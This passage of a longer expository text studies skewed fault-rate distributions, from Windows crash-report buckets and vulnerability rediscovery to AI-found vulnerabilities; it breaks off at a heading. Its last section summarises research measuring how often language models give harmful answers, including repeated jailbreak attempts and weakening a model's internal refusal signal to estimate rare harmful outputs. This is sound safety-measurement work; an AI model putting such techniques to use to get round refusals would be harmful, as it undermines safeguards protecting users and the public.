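Distinguishing a lognormal distribution of fault rates from other distributions requires failure counts from a very large amount of use. Microsoft has gathered such counts since 1999 through Windows Error Reporting (WER), a service that collects crash reports from about a billion computers. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues, 2009) describes the service's first ten years. Microsoft's engineers call faults "bugs" and failures "errors".

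Individual users see too few failures to notice any pattern. When Microsoft gave a test version of its MSN Explorer browser to 3.6 million people, fewer than 0.18% of them had two or more failures in 30 days.

### From a crash to a bucket

WER responds to events that the operating system can detect, such as a crash, a failed installation or a program that ignores its user for five seconds. It generally misses a program that quietly gives a wrong answer, which counted as a failure in the NASA and student experiments. A report goes through these steps:

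1. The user's computer makes a label from the name and version of the program, the name and version of the module that failed, and the position of the instruction that crashed.
2. If the user agrees, the computer sends the label to Microsoft. Reports with the same label form a *bucket*, which ideally stands for one fault.
3. More than 90% of reports stop there, because Microsoft already has enough data on that bucket. Otherwise the computer also sends a small extract of its memory, including the *stack trace*, a list of the function calls in progress at the time.
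4. A program on Microsoft's servers applies about 500 rules to the extract and may move the report to another bucket. It searches the stack trace for the function most likely to be at fault and skips routine ones, such as those that copy memory.

Programmers then usually start with the bucket that has the most reports.

### How concentrated the reports are

Glerum and colleagues examined a test version of Office 2010 that 9,000 people inside Microsoft had installed. They ranked each program's buckets by size. The table gives the share of buckets, counting from the largest, that it took to reach a quarter, half and three-quarters of the reports:

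| Program | A quarter of reports | Half | Three-quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excel | 0.23% | 1.9% | 12% |
| Outlook | 0.058% | 0.58% | 6.9% |
| PowerPoint | 0.11% | 0.60% | 8.6% |
| Word | 0.057% | 0.33% | 8.3% |

The last quarter of the reports fell into the remaining 88–93% of the buckets. On average, a bucket in the first quarter of the reports had 390 to 1,600 times as many reports as one in the last quarter.

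The 500 largest buckets held 65% of all reports for Windows Vista and 58% for its first major update, Service Pack 1. Glerum and colleagues found that the distribution generally flattens like this over successive updates, as programmers remove the most frequent faults. The distribution also has a long tail. One sample of 300 million reports filled 25 million buckets, an average of 12 reports each.

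Fixing the largest buckets can bring quick results. In May 2007, a supplier of software that runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, started using WER and dealt with the 20 most reported problems in its code within 30 days. Within five months, as users installed the fixes, the supplier's share of all kernel crashes fell from 7.6% to 3.8%.

### The claim that 1% of bugs cause half of all errors

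The claim appears to come from an email that Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, sent to customers on 2 October 2002, which the news site eWeek printed as *Full Text of 10/02 Ballmer Memo*. Ballmer wrote that about 20% of the bugs in the reports caused 80% of all errors, and that 1% caused half. He didn't name the products behind these figures or explain how Microsoft had calculated them. He also wrote that error reports had helped Microsoft eliminate more than half of all errors in Office XP with the product's second service pack.

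Microsoft TechNet's *Work Harder, Not Smarter* later repeated both figures as the result of Microsoft's own analysis. Hardcore Software's *061. BSoD to Watson*, an insider's recollection, differs slightly: the most frequent 20% or so of crash types made up more than 80% of all crashes. That is closer to what WER measures, because each bucket is a kind of crash and only approximates a bug.

The Office 2010 data agree fairly well with Ballmer's figures. Half of the reports came from 0.3% to 1.9% of the buckets, depending on the program, and the largest 20% of buckets must have held at least 77% of the reports in every program. This doesn't verify the 2002 analysis, which covered earlier software.

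The 1% also depends on how long the maker has been collecting reports, because faults that nobody has reported are not in the total. In the 1,000-fault program built from Adams's table, the 14 most frequent faults cause 54% of the failures. If nobody fixed anything, customers would have run into 191 faults after 100 years of pooled use, and those 14 would be 7% of them. After 10,000 years they would have run into 954, and the same 14 would be 1.5%, even though the program's fault rates had not changed.

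### When a bucket is not a fault

One fault can fill several buckets. In the Office test, programmers later traced some buckets to a fault that had another, primary bucket. These buckets held between 8% of reports (for Outlook) and 31% (for PowerPoint). A further 4–10% of reports were each the only one in their bucket.

Stray reports of this kind exaggerate the skew. If a program has ten faults with 100 reports each, and ten of the reports on each fault each go into a separate bucket, the program appears to have ten frequent faults and 100 rare ones. Six of the 110 buckets, or about 5%, hold over half the reports, although the ten actual faults are equally frequent.

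Splitting a frequent fault into several large buckets makes each bucket look less important than the fault is. The labels include version numbers, so a fault that survives into a new version gets a new label. Its reports may stay in separate buckets until a programmer or the server's rules combine them.

Several faults can also share a bucket. Windows XP could not trace which part of a program was holding up the rest, so WER put all the hangs of one version of a program together. A bucket like that makes failures look more concentrated than they are. If a rare fault is counted in a frequent fault's bucket, the fault count is too low and the tail looks too short. Glerum and colleagues considered merging much less common than splitting. As they improved their rules, they moved at most 3.7% of any month's kernel crashes to a different bucket, though this figure includes only the mistakes that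 the new rules caught.

Stack traces are often ambiguous. *Stack Trace-Based Crash Deduplication with Transformer Adaptation* (Al Mamun, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) describes two crash reports from Eclipse, a programming tool, that share an error type, a first function and then 27 consecutive calls, yet come from different faults. *GPTrace* (2025) compared tools that automatically group crashes, using crashes with known causes. One tool, which required nearly identical stack traces, split crashes from the same fault into many groups, while two others grouped crashes from different faults together.

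A skewed distribution of fault rates produces many single reports even when the sorting is perfect. After 1,000 years of pooled use without fixes, customers of the Adams-based program would have reported 551 faults, 201 of them exactly once. Some of Office's single reports may therefore have come from genuine rare faults, which would recur only with much more use. Glerum and colleagues assumed that every bucket with a single report was a sorting mistake, because in their experience real bugs always recur.

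### Missing reports and faulty hardware

Users report some failures more often than others. Glerum and colleagues estimated that users submitted 40–50% of error reports on Windows XP and 70–80% on Vista. The differences within one program can be much larger. In *The most fun you'll ever have dealing with Firefox crashes*, a 2025 FOSDEM talk, a manager at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said that users report about 70% of crashes that close the whole browser, 30% of those that close one tab and 0.1% of those in background processes. At those rates, a background fault would have to cause about 700 times as many crashes as one that closes the browser to produce the same number of reports.

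A single computer can also send many reports. In February 2007 a malicious program called Renos made the Windows desktop crash and restart repeatedly. These crashes produced almost 1.2 million reports a day at their peak, and one infected machine sent 27,000 reports.

Hardware faults cause some crashes. A defective memory chip can change a single bit and make a correct program crash almost anywhere. In March 2026 Gabriele Svelto, an engineer at Mozilla, described a week in which Firefox users sent about 470,000 crash reports. About 25,000 of them, or 5%, showed signs of a changed bit. Svelto thought the detection method missed at least half of such cases, which would put the share at 10% or more. Mozilla had also begun to run a short memory test on users' machines after a crash, and it found one hardware problem for every two suspected cases.

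Crashes from bad memory lengthen the tail because many of them happen only once. A developer of a widely used phone app told Svelto that its crash reports were "a sea of single-instance crashes", and that the team ignored any new crash until it had happened twice. Svelto said that crashes from bad hardware were also swamping those from rare but genuine faults in Firefox's reports. But hardware crashes can also cluster in one bucket and look like a moderately frequent software fault. This happens with Firefox's garbage collector, which frees unused memory and reads so much data that it often runs into a bad bit.

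### Mullen and Gokhale on rediscoveries

The number of reports of each fault provides another test of the argument for a lognormal. Two faults with the same rate can have different numbers of reports by chance. A fault that causes one report a year on average has a 37% chance of causing none in a given year, a 37% chance of causing one and a 26% chance of causing more. If the rates follow a lognormal distribution, the counts follow a distribution called the *discrete lognormal*, which combines the variation in rates with this chance variation. In *Software Defect Rediscoveries*, Mullen and Gokhale (2005) fitted this distribution to the number of reports of each defect.

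Miranskyy and colleagues could not fit a lognormal, a geometric distribution or a power law to their own data from four releases of a large business product. They got a reasonable fit by joining two flexible curves, one for defects with few rediscoveries and one for defects with many. The skew also varied between releases. About 87 defects in the first release were each rediscovered more than ten times in that release's second year, compared with eight in the third release (both counts are scaled to protect the company's data).

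This is evidence against a universal lognormal, but it isn't conclusive. The comparison they published used continuous curves, but many defects have only a few rediscoveries, and chance has a large effect on such small counts. Each of the two curves they joined also has four adjustable parameters, which makes a good fit easier. The data may be distorted as well, because customers often don't report mild failures or ones that disappear after a restart. Miranskyy and colleagues thought this could make the distribution look less skewed than it is.

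Missing duplicates are a more serious problem in public bug trackers. Shape of Code's *Predicting reports of new faults by counting past reports* (2026) found that only about 7% of reports for KDE, a collection of free desktop software, were duplicates. Some trackers show people similar reports before they submit a new one, and many people then don't submit theirs. Al Mamun and colleagues found that 87–91% of buckets in three older collections, from Eclipse, NetBeans and Gnome, had just one report, compared with only 8% in a collection from Ubuntu. A gap that large probably reflects how people collected and sorted the reports more than how often the faults caused failures.

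### The Good-Turing estimate

A software maker may want to know how likely the next report is to show a fault that nobody has reported before. Alan Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good found a way to estimate this without assuming any particular distribution of rates:

chance that the next report shows a new fault ≈ faults reported exactly once / total number of reports

If one report were removed at random from the collection, its fault would be absent from the remaining reports only if it had been reported exactly once. The formula gives the chance of picking such a report. The next report to arrive is in almost the same position as the one removed, so its chance of showing a new fault is about the same. The earlier estimate for the unseen faults in the Boeing program D3 was based on the same reasoning, with executions in place of reports.

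If customers reported every failure in the Adams-based program, 1,000 years of pooled use without fixes would produce about 8,440 reports. With 201 faults reported exactly once, the estimated share of failures caused by unseen faults is 201/8,440, or 2.4%. Calculating the share directly from the fault rates gives the same result, because the 449 unseen faults cause 0.20 of the program's 8.4 failures a year.

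For the Office test, the estimated chance that the next report would open a new bucket is the share of reports that were alone in their buckets, which was 4.4% for Excel and 10% for Outlook. If some of these single reports were sorting mistakes, the chance of a new *fault* was lower.

The estimate does not reveal how many faults remain, because a few rare faults can have the same combined rate as thousands of far rarer ones. Ecologists face the same difficulty when they estimate the number of insect species in a forest from a sample. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied their methods to software testing. One of these methods, due to the statistician Anne Chao, gives an approximate lower limit for the number of unseen species:

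(number seen once)² / (2 × number seen twice)

In the Adams-based program, 90 faults would have been reported twice, so the limit is 201²/180, or about 224. The true number is 449, and it could be much higher without noticeably changing the reports.

If testers have seen no failures, no fault has been reported exactly once, so the Good-Turing formula puts the chance of a new failure at zero, which is clearly too optimistic. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes counting the different paths that inputs take through the program instead. If any new failure would also show up as a new path, the estimated chance of a new path is an upper limit on the chance of a new failure. Böhme tested path counts on six open-source programs, using a tool that generated test inputs for a combined 8.2 months. The estimates became more accurate as the inputs accumulated, even though the tool was biased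 towards inputs similar to those that had already revealed new paths.

For reports from users, the formula also assumes that the next report comes from the same mix of faults as the earlier ones. A new version of the program or a fix breaks this assumption. Missing duplicates can distort the result even more. For the collections that Al Mamun and colleagues used, the formula gives at least a 74% chance that the next Eclipse report opens a new bucket, but only 2% for Ubuntu.

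Shape of Code tried to estimate the total number of faults from the number of repeat reports between one new fault and the next. If a program has 1,000 faults and users have found half of them, about three repeats should arrive before the next new fault. But the standard deviation is 3.5, so a single gap is almost useless for estimating the total. Averaging over a hundred gaps would reduce the standard deviation to roughly a tenth of that, but the estimate would still depend on the assumed distribution of rates. Shape of Code used an exponential distribution, in which the most frequent 1% of faults cause only about 6% of failures.

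## Security vulnerabilities: rare faults that attackers look for

A *vulnerability* is a fault that an attacker can exploit, for example to read private data or take control of a computer. Crash reports come from people who use a program normally. How often a vulnerability occurs in normal use is a poor guide to its danger, because an attacker is trying to make the program fail.

Suppose a program mishandles one of the roughly 4.3 billion 32-bit numbers. If it receives one random number a second, it fails about once every 136 years. An attacker who knows the number can change the usage profile by sending that number at will, and the same fault then causes a failure on every attempt.

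How long an attacker takes to find a fault depends on the method of search. Someone who reads the source code may notice in an afternoon a fault that no customer has ever triggered. *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (Rescorla, 2004) points out that ordinary faults often cause obvious failures in normal operation, whereas people usually have to inspect the code to find vulnerabilities. Years of ordinary use may therefore lead to few vulnerabilities being fixed. The earlier formulas still apply if L is the rate at which a fault turns up per hour of search and t is the total search time.

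### One attacker and a million faults

*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) illustrates the attacker's advantage with a program that has a million faults, each of which causes a failure once per billion hours of testing on average. Together they cause one failure per 1,000 hours. Paddy, who wants to break into a British Army computer, tests the program for 1,000 hours a year and can expect to find one fault. Brian, who defends the computer, has the source code, a large staff and the equivalent of 10 million hours of testing a year.

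Brian can expect to find about 10,000 faults in the first year, which is 1% of the total, so there is only a 1% chance that he has found Paddy's fault. Anderson gave the figures as 100,000 and 10%, ten times what his rates imply, so correcting them strengthens his argument. Removing 10,000 faults lengthens Paddy's next search only from 1,000 hours to about 1,010.

Anderson considered three things that might help the defender. First, perhaps only 1% of the faults affect security, but Paddy could make up for that with just 100 helpers. Second, a single change, such as a new compiler, may remove a whole class of faults. Third, the designers may keep the security-critical part of the system small enough to search completely, though Anderson thought the market discouraged this.

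The example gives every fault the same very low rate, so Brian's work barely overlaps with Paddy's. If the rates vary widely, both tend to find the frequent faults first, and Brian removes many that Paddy would have found. Suppose the rates in the 1,000-fault program built from Adams's table were the rates at which searching finds each fault. After 1,000 years of pooled search, the defenders would have removed faults that made up 98% of the original total rate. An attacker who then searched for ten years, 1% of the defenders' effort, would still expect to find two faults that the defenders had missed. If only one fault in 100 is a vulnerability, the attacker would have about a 2% chance of finding one.

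*The worst truism in information security* argues that the saying that attackers need one vulnerability while defenders must be perfect is misleading, because it treats finding and fixing faults as a security team's only job. Defenders can also detect an intrusion or design a system so that one fault gives an attacker little access.

### The 1/t decline

Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, tried to explain why large programs improve so slowly under testing. Write E for the program's failure rate after t tests, when programmers fix on sight. Brady and colleagues derived a looser form of Bishop and Bloomfield's N/(et) bound, then went further and argued that in a large program Et stays close to some constant k over a wide range of t, so that

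E ≈ k/t

The corresponding distribution has k dL/L faults with rates between L and L + dL. Multiplying by L exp(−Lt) and integrating over all rates gives k/t. Each tenfold band of rates contains the same number of faults, about 2.3 times k.

For example, if k is 50, the program fails once every 20 hours after 1,000 hours of testing, and once every 200 hours after 10,000. Programmers fix about 115 faults between the 1,000th hour and the 10,000th. To reach one failure every 2,000 hours, they must fix about 115 more, which takes another 90,000 hours of testing.

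The bound holds, but it doesn't imply that Et stays constant. If all faults had the same rate, Et would rise to a peak and then fall exponentially. In the 1,000-fault program, Et is 32 after ten years of pooled use, 104 after 100, 201 after 1,000 and 94 after 10,000. It varies by a factor of six while the failure rate falls by a factor of more than 300, so 1/t is a reasonable approximation over this range. Brady and colleagues thought Adams's data agreed well with their distribution, except among the more frequent faults.

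The value of k also depends on who is testing. Brady and colleagues observed that a team quickly reaches diminishing returns, but that a new tester often finds important faults soon after taking over. The first team's tests covered only part of what the program can do. An attacker is also a new tester and has a reason to try inputs that the first team left out.

### When openness helps both sides equally

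Supporters of open-source software argue that publishing source code lets more people find and fix vulnerabilities, while opponents reply that it also helps attackers find them. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, Anderson (2002) used the 1/t decline to argue that the two effects cancel under ideal conditions.

Suppose that hiding the source code makes every fault λ times harder to find. If the defenders have tested for t hours with the code and the attackers must search without it, the attackers find faults at the rate k/(λt), and secrecy helps the defence by a factor of λ. But if the defenders also had to test without the code, their t hours were worth only t/λ hours of open testing. The attackers' rate is then

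(1/λ) × k/(t/λ) = k/t

which is the same as for an open program. Secrecy makes each fault harder to attack, but it also leaves more faults in the program.

Makers of closed software have their own source code, but Anderson argued that this advantage soon becomes unimportant, because a few dozen employees may test a product with the code before tens of thousands of outsiders test it without the code. *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent* (2005) lists the assumptions behind the result: the program has enough faults for averages to be meaningful, the faults are independent, testers find them at random, and programmers fix them at once.

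The exact cancellation also requires the 1/t decline. Suppose secrecy makes faults in the Adams-based program ten times harder to find. After the defenders have searched for 1,000 years, an attacker would find 0.20 faults a year if the program had always been open and 0.10 if it had always been closed, so secrecy would help the defenders. After 10,000 years, the attacker would find 0.009 faults a year in the open program and 0.020 in the closed one, so openness would help the defenders instead.

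Real searches violate the other assumptions too. The cryptographic processors that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs had been around for some 20 years with little outside attention, according to Anderson. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more because they now knew where to look. Customers also take time to install fixes, and once someone publishes a vulnerability, attackers can use it against every customer who has not installed the fix, however rare the fault was.

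### Whether fixing vulnerabilities uses them up

If a program has so many vulnerabilities that nobody else is likely to find a particular one, publishing and fixing it may do more harm than good. Rescorla expressed this as a comparison of costs. Publication leads to attacks on computers whose owners are slow to install the fix. Silence costs nothing unless a hostile person finds the same vulnerability, in which case there is a period of secret attacks before the public ones. Publication therefore reduces the expected damage only if

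p × (cost of secret attacks + cost of public attacks) > cost of public attacks

where p is the chance that an attacker rediscovers the vulnerability. If secret attacks cost a quarter as much as public ones, p must be above 80%.

To estimate p, Rescorla looked for signs that programs were running out of vulnerabilities. He used ICAT, a US government index, to examine Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, which had between 39 and 111 recorded vulnerabilities each. None showed a statistically significant decline in discoveries as it aged. When he grouped vulnerabilities by the year they entered the code, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. Pooling all the data gave a half-life of about 2.5 years, but he considered this too favourable because the study period was too short to include many old vulnerabilities.

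The rate of discovery could have stayed constant while the supply of vulnerabilities shrank, if more people were searching as the remaining ones became harder to find. Rescorla had no measure of their effort. He also assumed that every remaining vulnerability was equally likely to be found next, as in the Jelinski–Moranda model. If the rates are skewed, a vulnerability that someone has just found is probably easier to find than most of the rest, so it is more likely to be found again than the average vulnerability in the program. Rescorla allowed for this when he suggested that a few obvious vulnerabilities might coexist with a large population that hardly shrinks.

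In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) used better data on a single system, OpenBSD, whose developers prioritize security. ICAT often listed only recent versions as affected, so old vulnerabilities could look new. Ozment and Schechter instead traced each vulnerability through the history of the source code. Of 140 vulnerabilities reported over 7.5 years, 87 were already in the version released in May 1998. Reports of these old vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, which is strong evidence of a decline. Even so, it took at least 2.6 years for half of them to be reported.

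The counts from the two halves fit more than one kind of decline. With constant search effort, an exponential decline that matched them would produce about 20 more of these vulnerabilities in the next 7.5 years. A 1/t decline would match them equally well if the search had begun about two years before the study, and it would produce about 33. Ozment and Schechter used a logarithmic model by John Musa to estimate that 67.6% of the old vulnerabilities had been reported. But the expected number of discoveries in that model grows without limit, so it gives no total from which to calculate a percentage.

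Later studies had mixed results. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla, 66 for the Apache web server and 21 for Tomcat. Their findings did not support the idea that fixes become less frequent as a product ages. Shi, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD study to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox. They found fewer known vulnerabilities per line of code in later releases of both, but this may be partly because people have had less time to find the vulnerabilities in recent releases. By their more cautious estimate, half of the OpenBSD vulnerabilities lasted more than 16 months before a fix, and a tenth lasted more than seven years.

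### Two people finding the same vulnerability

The rate of rediscovery measures depletion more directly. If defenders often find the vulnerabilities that attackers already have, their work leaves attackers with fewer to exploit. Governments that keep vulnerabilities secret for spying also need to know how likely others are to find them.

Two studies from 2017 reached different estimates of how often more than one person finds the same vulnerability. Ablon and Bogart, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report for the RAND Corporation, studied a private collection of more than 200 *zero-days*, vulnerabilities that the software's maker does not yet know about. They estimated a 5.7% chance per year that someone else would find and disclose a given zero-day, as CyberScoop reported. Herr, Schneier and Morris, in *Vulnerability Rediscovery*, looked for duplicate reports among more than 4,300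 vulnerabilities in browsers, Android and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They estimated that 15–20% of vulnerabilities are discovered independently by two or more people within a year.

The studies measured different things. Ablon and Bogart could observe a rediscovery only if it became public, so they missed cases where another government or a criminal group found the same vulnerability and kept it secret. Herr and colleagues counted reports to developers, many of them from people using similar tools on the same popular products. The vulnerabilities also differed, since a private collection contains those that other people's searches have missed, while a developer's list includes many that are easy to find.

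This last difference alone could produce a gap of the observed size. In the Adams-based program, an unfixed fault first found after ten years of pooled search has a 26% chance of turning up again in the next ten years of search. For a fault first found after 100 years, the chance of turning up again in the next ten is 5%, because the faults found later are rarer.

People searching independently can also find the same fault at about the same time. Heartbleed, a vulnerability in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years before a Google engineer and a team at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it within days of each other. Two people searching at random would seldom find the same old fault so close together, so something had probably drawn attention to that part of the code. Afterwards more people worked on OpenSSL, and by the end of 2016 they had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. Few had been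 known before Heartbleed, partly because so little effort had gone into looking for them.

### The cost of each further vulnerability

Fuzzing is automated testing with many random or randomly altered inputs. By 2020, Google was running it on more than 25,000 computers and had found about 16,000 faults in Chrome and 11,000 in open-source projects. In their paper *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) asked how many more vulnerabilities a tester would find with more machines.

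"Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery" reports tests of two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, totalling more than four years of processor time. The study simulated extra machines by dividing the recorded discovery times by the number of machines. This assumes that the machines share their results perfectly, so it gives the most favourable estimate of what extra machines can find. One experiment fuzzed 25 programs, each with at least one known vulnerability, 20 times each. With 32 times as many machines, an eight-minute test found only about four more vulnerabilities on average.

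Each doubling of the number of machines added roughly the same number of vulnerabilities, but finding the same set of known vulnerabilities twice as fast took only twice as many machines. An attacker can therefore repeat a defender's search with relatively few machines, but needs far more to find vulnerabilities the defender missed. For example, if a hundredfold increase in machines led to five new vulnerabilities, another doubling would add fewer than one on average, and finding five more would take another hundredfold increase.

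The distribution of Brady and colleagues would produce this pattern, because when each tenfold band of rates contains the same number of faults, each tenfold increase in testing reveals about the same number of new ones. But a lognormal distribution could look much the same over the limited range of effort that the experiment covered. The known vulnerabilities were also spread over 25 programs, so much of the variation in their rates was between programs. The result is therefore better evidence about how much fuzzing it takes to find vulnerabilities across many programs than about the distribution of rates within one.

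### Old vulnerabilities found by AI models

AI models can search in ways that fuzzers can't, for example by reading code and reasoning about the assumptions behind it. They can also write new tests for fuzzers to run. Google reported in November 2024 that tests written by AI had helped it find 26 vulnerabilities in open-source projects. One was in OpenSSL and had probably been there for two decades, despite years of fuzzing.

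In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. Automated tests had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without revealing the problem. Mozilla said the same month that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with the model. An earlier Claude model had found 22 for Firefox 148. For comparison, Shi and colleagues collected 1,630 Firefox vulnerabilities over nine years, or about 180 a year, though the two counts may be based on different definitions of a vulnerability.

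These vulnerabilities were clearly rare under the older methods. If the five million executions of the faulty line in FFmpeg had been independent, the rule of three would put the fault's rate below 0.6 per million executions, with 95% confidence. But a model that reads the line may notice the mistake quite often, so the fault's rate under this kind of search could be high. A vulnerability's great age shows only that it was in the long tail for earlier searchers. Companies also tend to publicise their oldest finds, so 27 years is weak evidence of the typical age.

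The jump from 22 to 271 in Firefox is equally ambiguous. The newer model may have reached a large population of rarer vulnerabilities, or Mozilla may have searched more code with more computing power. Without a measure of search effort, we can't tell from the counts which explanation is right. Rescorla had the same problem with human searchers.

Overlap between independent searches is better evidence. In 2026 OpenAI's Codex Security, an AI tool that looks for vulnerabilities, independently identified code patterns matching four of six vulnerabilities that the developers of dnsmasq, a small network program, later fixed in one release. An overlap this large suggests that these faults had become fairly easy to find. But with only six cases, the true share could be anywhere from 22% to 96%, and tools that search in similar ways will find more of the same faults than independent tools would.

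Researchers could test this properly by running one model many times on the same version of a program and recording how often it finds each vulnerability. If nearly all the vulnerabilities found turned up in several runs, further runs would add little, and the developers could fix most of what an attacker using that model would find. If many turned up only once, further runs would keep finding new ones, according to the Good-Turing estimate. The test would have to be repeated for a more capable model, which might easily find faults that the old one almost never found.

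## AI misbehaviour measured prompt by prompt

The programs in the NASA and student experiments always gave the same output for the same input. A language model usually doesn't, because it picks each *token* (a word or part of a word) at random from several candidates, in proportion to their probabilities. The same prompt can lead to a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next, so researchers can measure how often a single prompt produces a given behaviour. A prompt's *elicitation probability* is the chance that one sampled answer to it shows that behaviour.

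If this probability is one in 5,000, a tester who samples one answer will almost certainly miss the behaviour, and one who samples 100 answers has a 2% chance of seeing it. A user who sends the prompt 5,000 times has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once.

### Ten thousand answers to the same request

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models without trying to bypass the models' refusals. They first had each model answer each request once, always taking the most likely token. They then sampled 10,000 answers to each request and used another language model to judge which were harmful.

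| Model | Requests with a harmful answer when the model takes the likeliest tokens | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Sampling one answer per request would have turned up five harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B. When each request was sampled 10,000 times, about 232 requests produced at least one harmful answer.

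Some of these may be false alarms. If the judge wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests even if the model always refused. For Olmo-3-7B, the same judge flagged answers to only 17.9% of the requests. If its errors are spread evenly, its error rate on that model's answers can't be much above one in 50,000, though it could be higher on another model's wording. False alarms are a much less likely explanation for requests that produced dozens of harmful answers than for those that produced one.

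To avoid taking so many samples, Angell and colleagues used *importance sampling*. They weakened the internal signal associated with refusal in each model, sampled from the altered model, and gave each harmful answer less weight the more the alteration had raised its probability. For example, suppose 50 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and each was 1,000 times as likely to come from the altered model as from the original. The original model's elicitation probability is then about (50/500)/1,000, or one in 10,000.

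This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling for similar accuracy. It requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models. Some of the estimates are far too small to check against 10,000 ordinary samples. The lowest non-zero estimate Angell and colleagues list is five in a trillion.

### The long tail of prompts that almost never work

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examines the low end of the distribution, using records of repeated attempts to *jailbreak* models, or get them to comply with requests they should refuse. The data cover 159 harmful prompts and models from 2024 or earlier, including versions of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini.

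If attempts on a prompt succeed independently with probability p, the probability that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls exponentially with k. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed this for individual prompts. But the share of all prompts on which every attempt had failed fell much more slowly, roughly as a power of k, because the prompts had very different success probabilities. Attempts on the easy prompts succeeded early, and the prompts that remained were ones on which attempts almost never succeeded.

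A prompt drops out of the count after its first success, just as a fault drops out of a program if it is fixed after its first failure, so the same mathematics applies. If p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and the density of prompts near p = 0 is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹, then the share of prompts with no success after k attempts is proportional to k⁻ᵇ for large k. When b is 0.5, ten times as many attempts leave about a third as many prompts.

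Llama 3 8B did not follow the pattern, because attackers succeeded on every prompt within the permitted number of attempts, leaving no long tail of resistant prompts. For the other models, the lowest probabilities come partly from a fitted curve, because a few thousand attempts are too few to distinguish a probability of one in a million from zero. Adams had the same difficulty with his rarest class of faults.

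### A forecast from the ten riskiest prompts

Developers worry more about the other end of the distribution. A safety test may contain a thousand prompts, while users send billions, some of which will be more dangerous than anything in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a way to predict how dangerous the worst of them will be. (The lead author is Erik Jones of Anthropic, not the software researcher Derek Jones.) The method has five steps:

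1. Draw a test set of m prompts from the same source as the n prompts expected in deployment, and measure each one's elicitation probability p.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate from their ranks how rare each one is. The third highest of 1,000 scores, for instance, is roughly a three-in-1,000 score.
4. Fit a straight line to these ten points: ln(share of prompts that score at least this high) = a × score + b.
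5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, read off the score, and convert it back to a probability, p = exp(−exp(−score)).

Along such a line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. Suppose the line puts the one-in-100 prompt at a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the one-in-1,000 prompt at 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, and it shrinks by another quarter with every further factor of ten:

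| How rare the prompt is | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| One in 100 | One in 100 million |
| One in 1,000 | One in a million |
| One in 10,000 | One in 32,000 |
| One in 100,000 | One in 2,400 |
| One in a million | One in 340 |

If this line held for the whole distribution, the riskiest 0.1% of prompts would account for about 96% of the harmful answers. Prompts so risky that only about one in 100,000 is as bad or worse would contribute the most, and a test set of 1,000 prompts has only about a 1% chance of containing one.

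The argument for a straight line comes from *extreme-value theory*, the statistics of extremes such as the highest flood in a century. For a wide range of distributions, the distribution of the largest of many independent draws tends towards one of three forms. The tail of one of these, the Gumbel form, becomes straight on this kind of plot. Jones and colleagues expected the Gumbel form because a model's training loss falls along a similar line as developers add computing power, and picking the worst of n prompts resembles a search with n steps.

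That analogy is not a proof. A distribution can also belong to the Gumbel family without having a straight tail over a long range. The bell curve belongs to it, but its tail keeps bending downwards, so a line fitted to ten scores and extended far enough would overshoot. Only tests can show whether the line works.

### Worst-query risk and aggregate risk

The highest elicitation probability among n prompts is the *worst-query risk*. The *aggregate risk* is the probability of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each of the n prompts once:

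aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The two can differ enormously. Suppose users send 100,000 prompts, and the risk is either spread evenly over them or confined to four:

| | Even risk | Concentrated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probabilities | One in 50,000 for every prompt | One in two for four prompts, zero for the rest |
| Expected harmful answers | 2 | 2 |
| Aggregate risk | 86% | 94% |
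| Worst-query risk | 0.00002 | 0.5 |

A developer who tests 1,000 of these prompts and samples one answer to each has about a 2% chance of seeing a harmful answer in either case. With 1,000 answers to each prompt, the developer can expect about 20 harmful answers in the even case. The extra sampling helps little in the concentrated case, because there is a 96% chance that the test set includes none of the four dangerous prompts.

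Jones and colleagues forecast the aggregate risk by drawing simulated prompts from the measured distribution, using the fitted line for the part beyond the test set. They also forecast the *behaviour frequency*, the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. In their tests, the aggregate risk could be high even when no single prompt had a high elicitation probability.

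### How accurate the forecasts were

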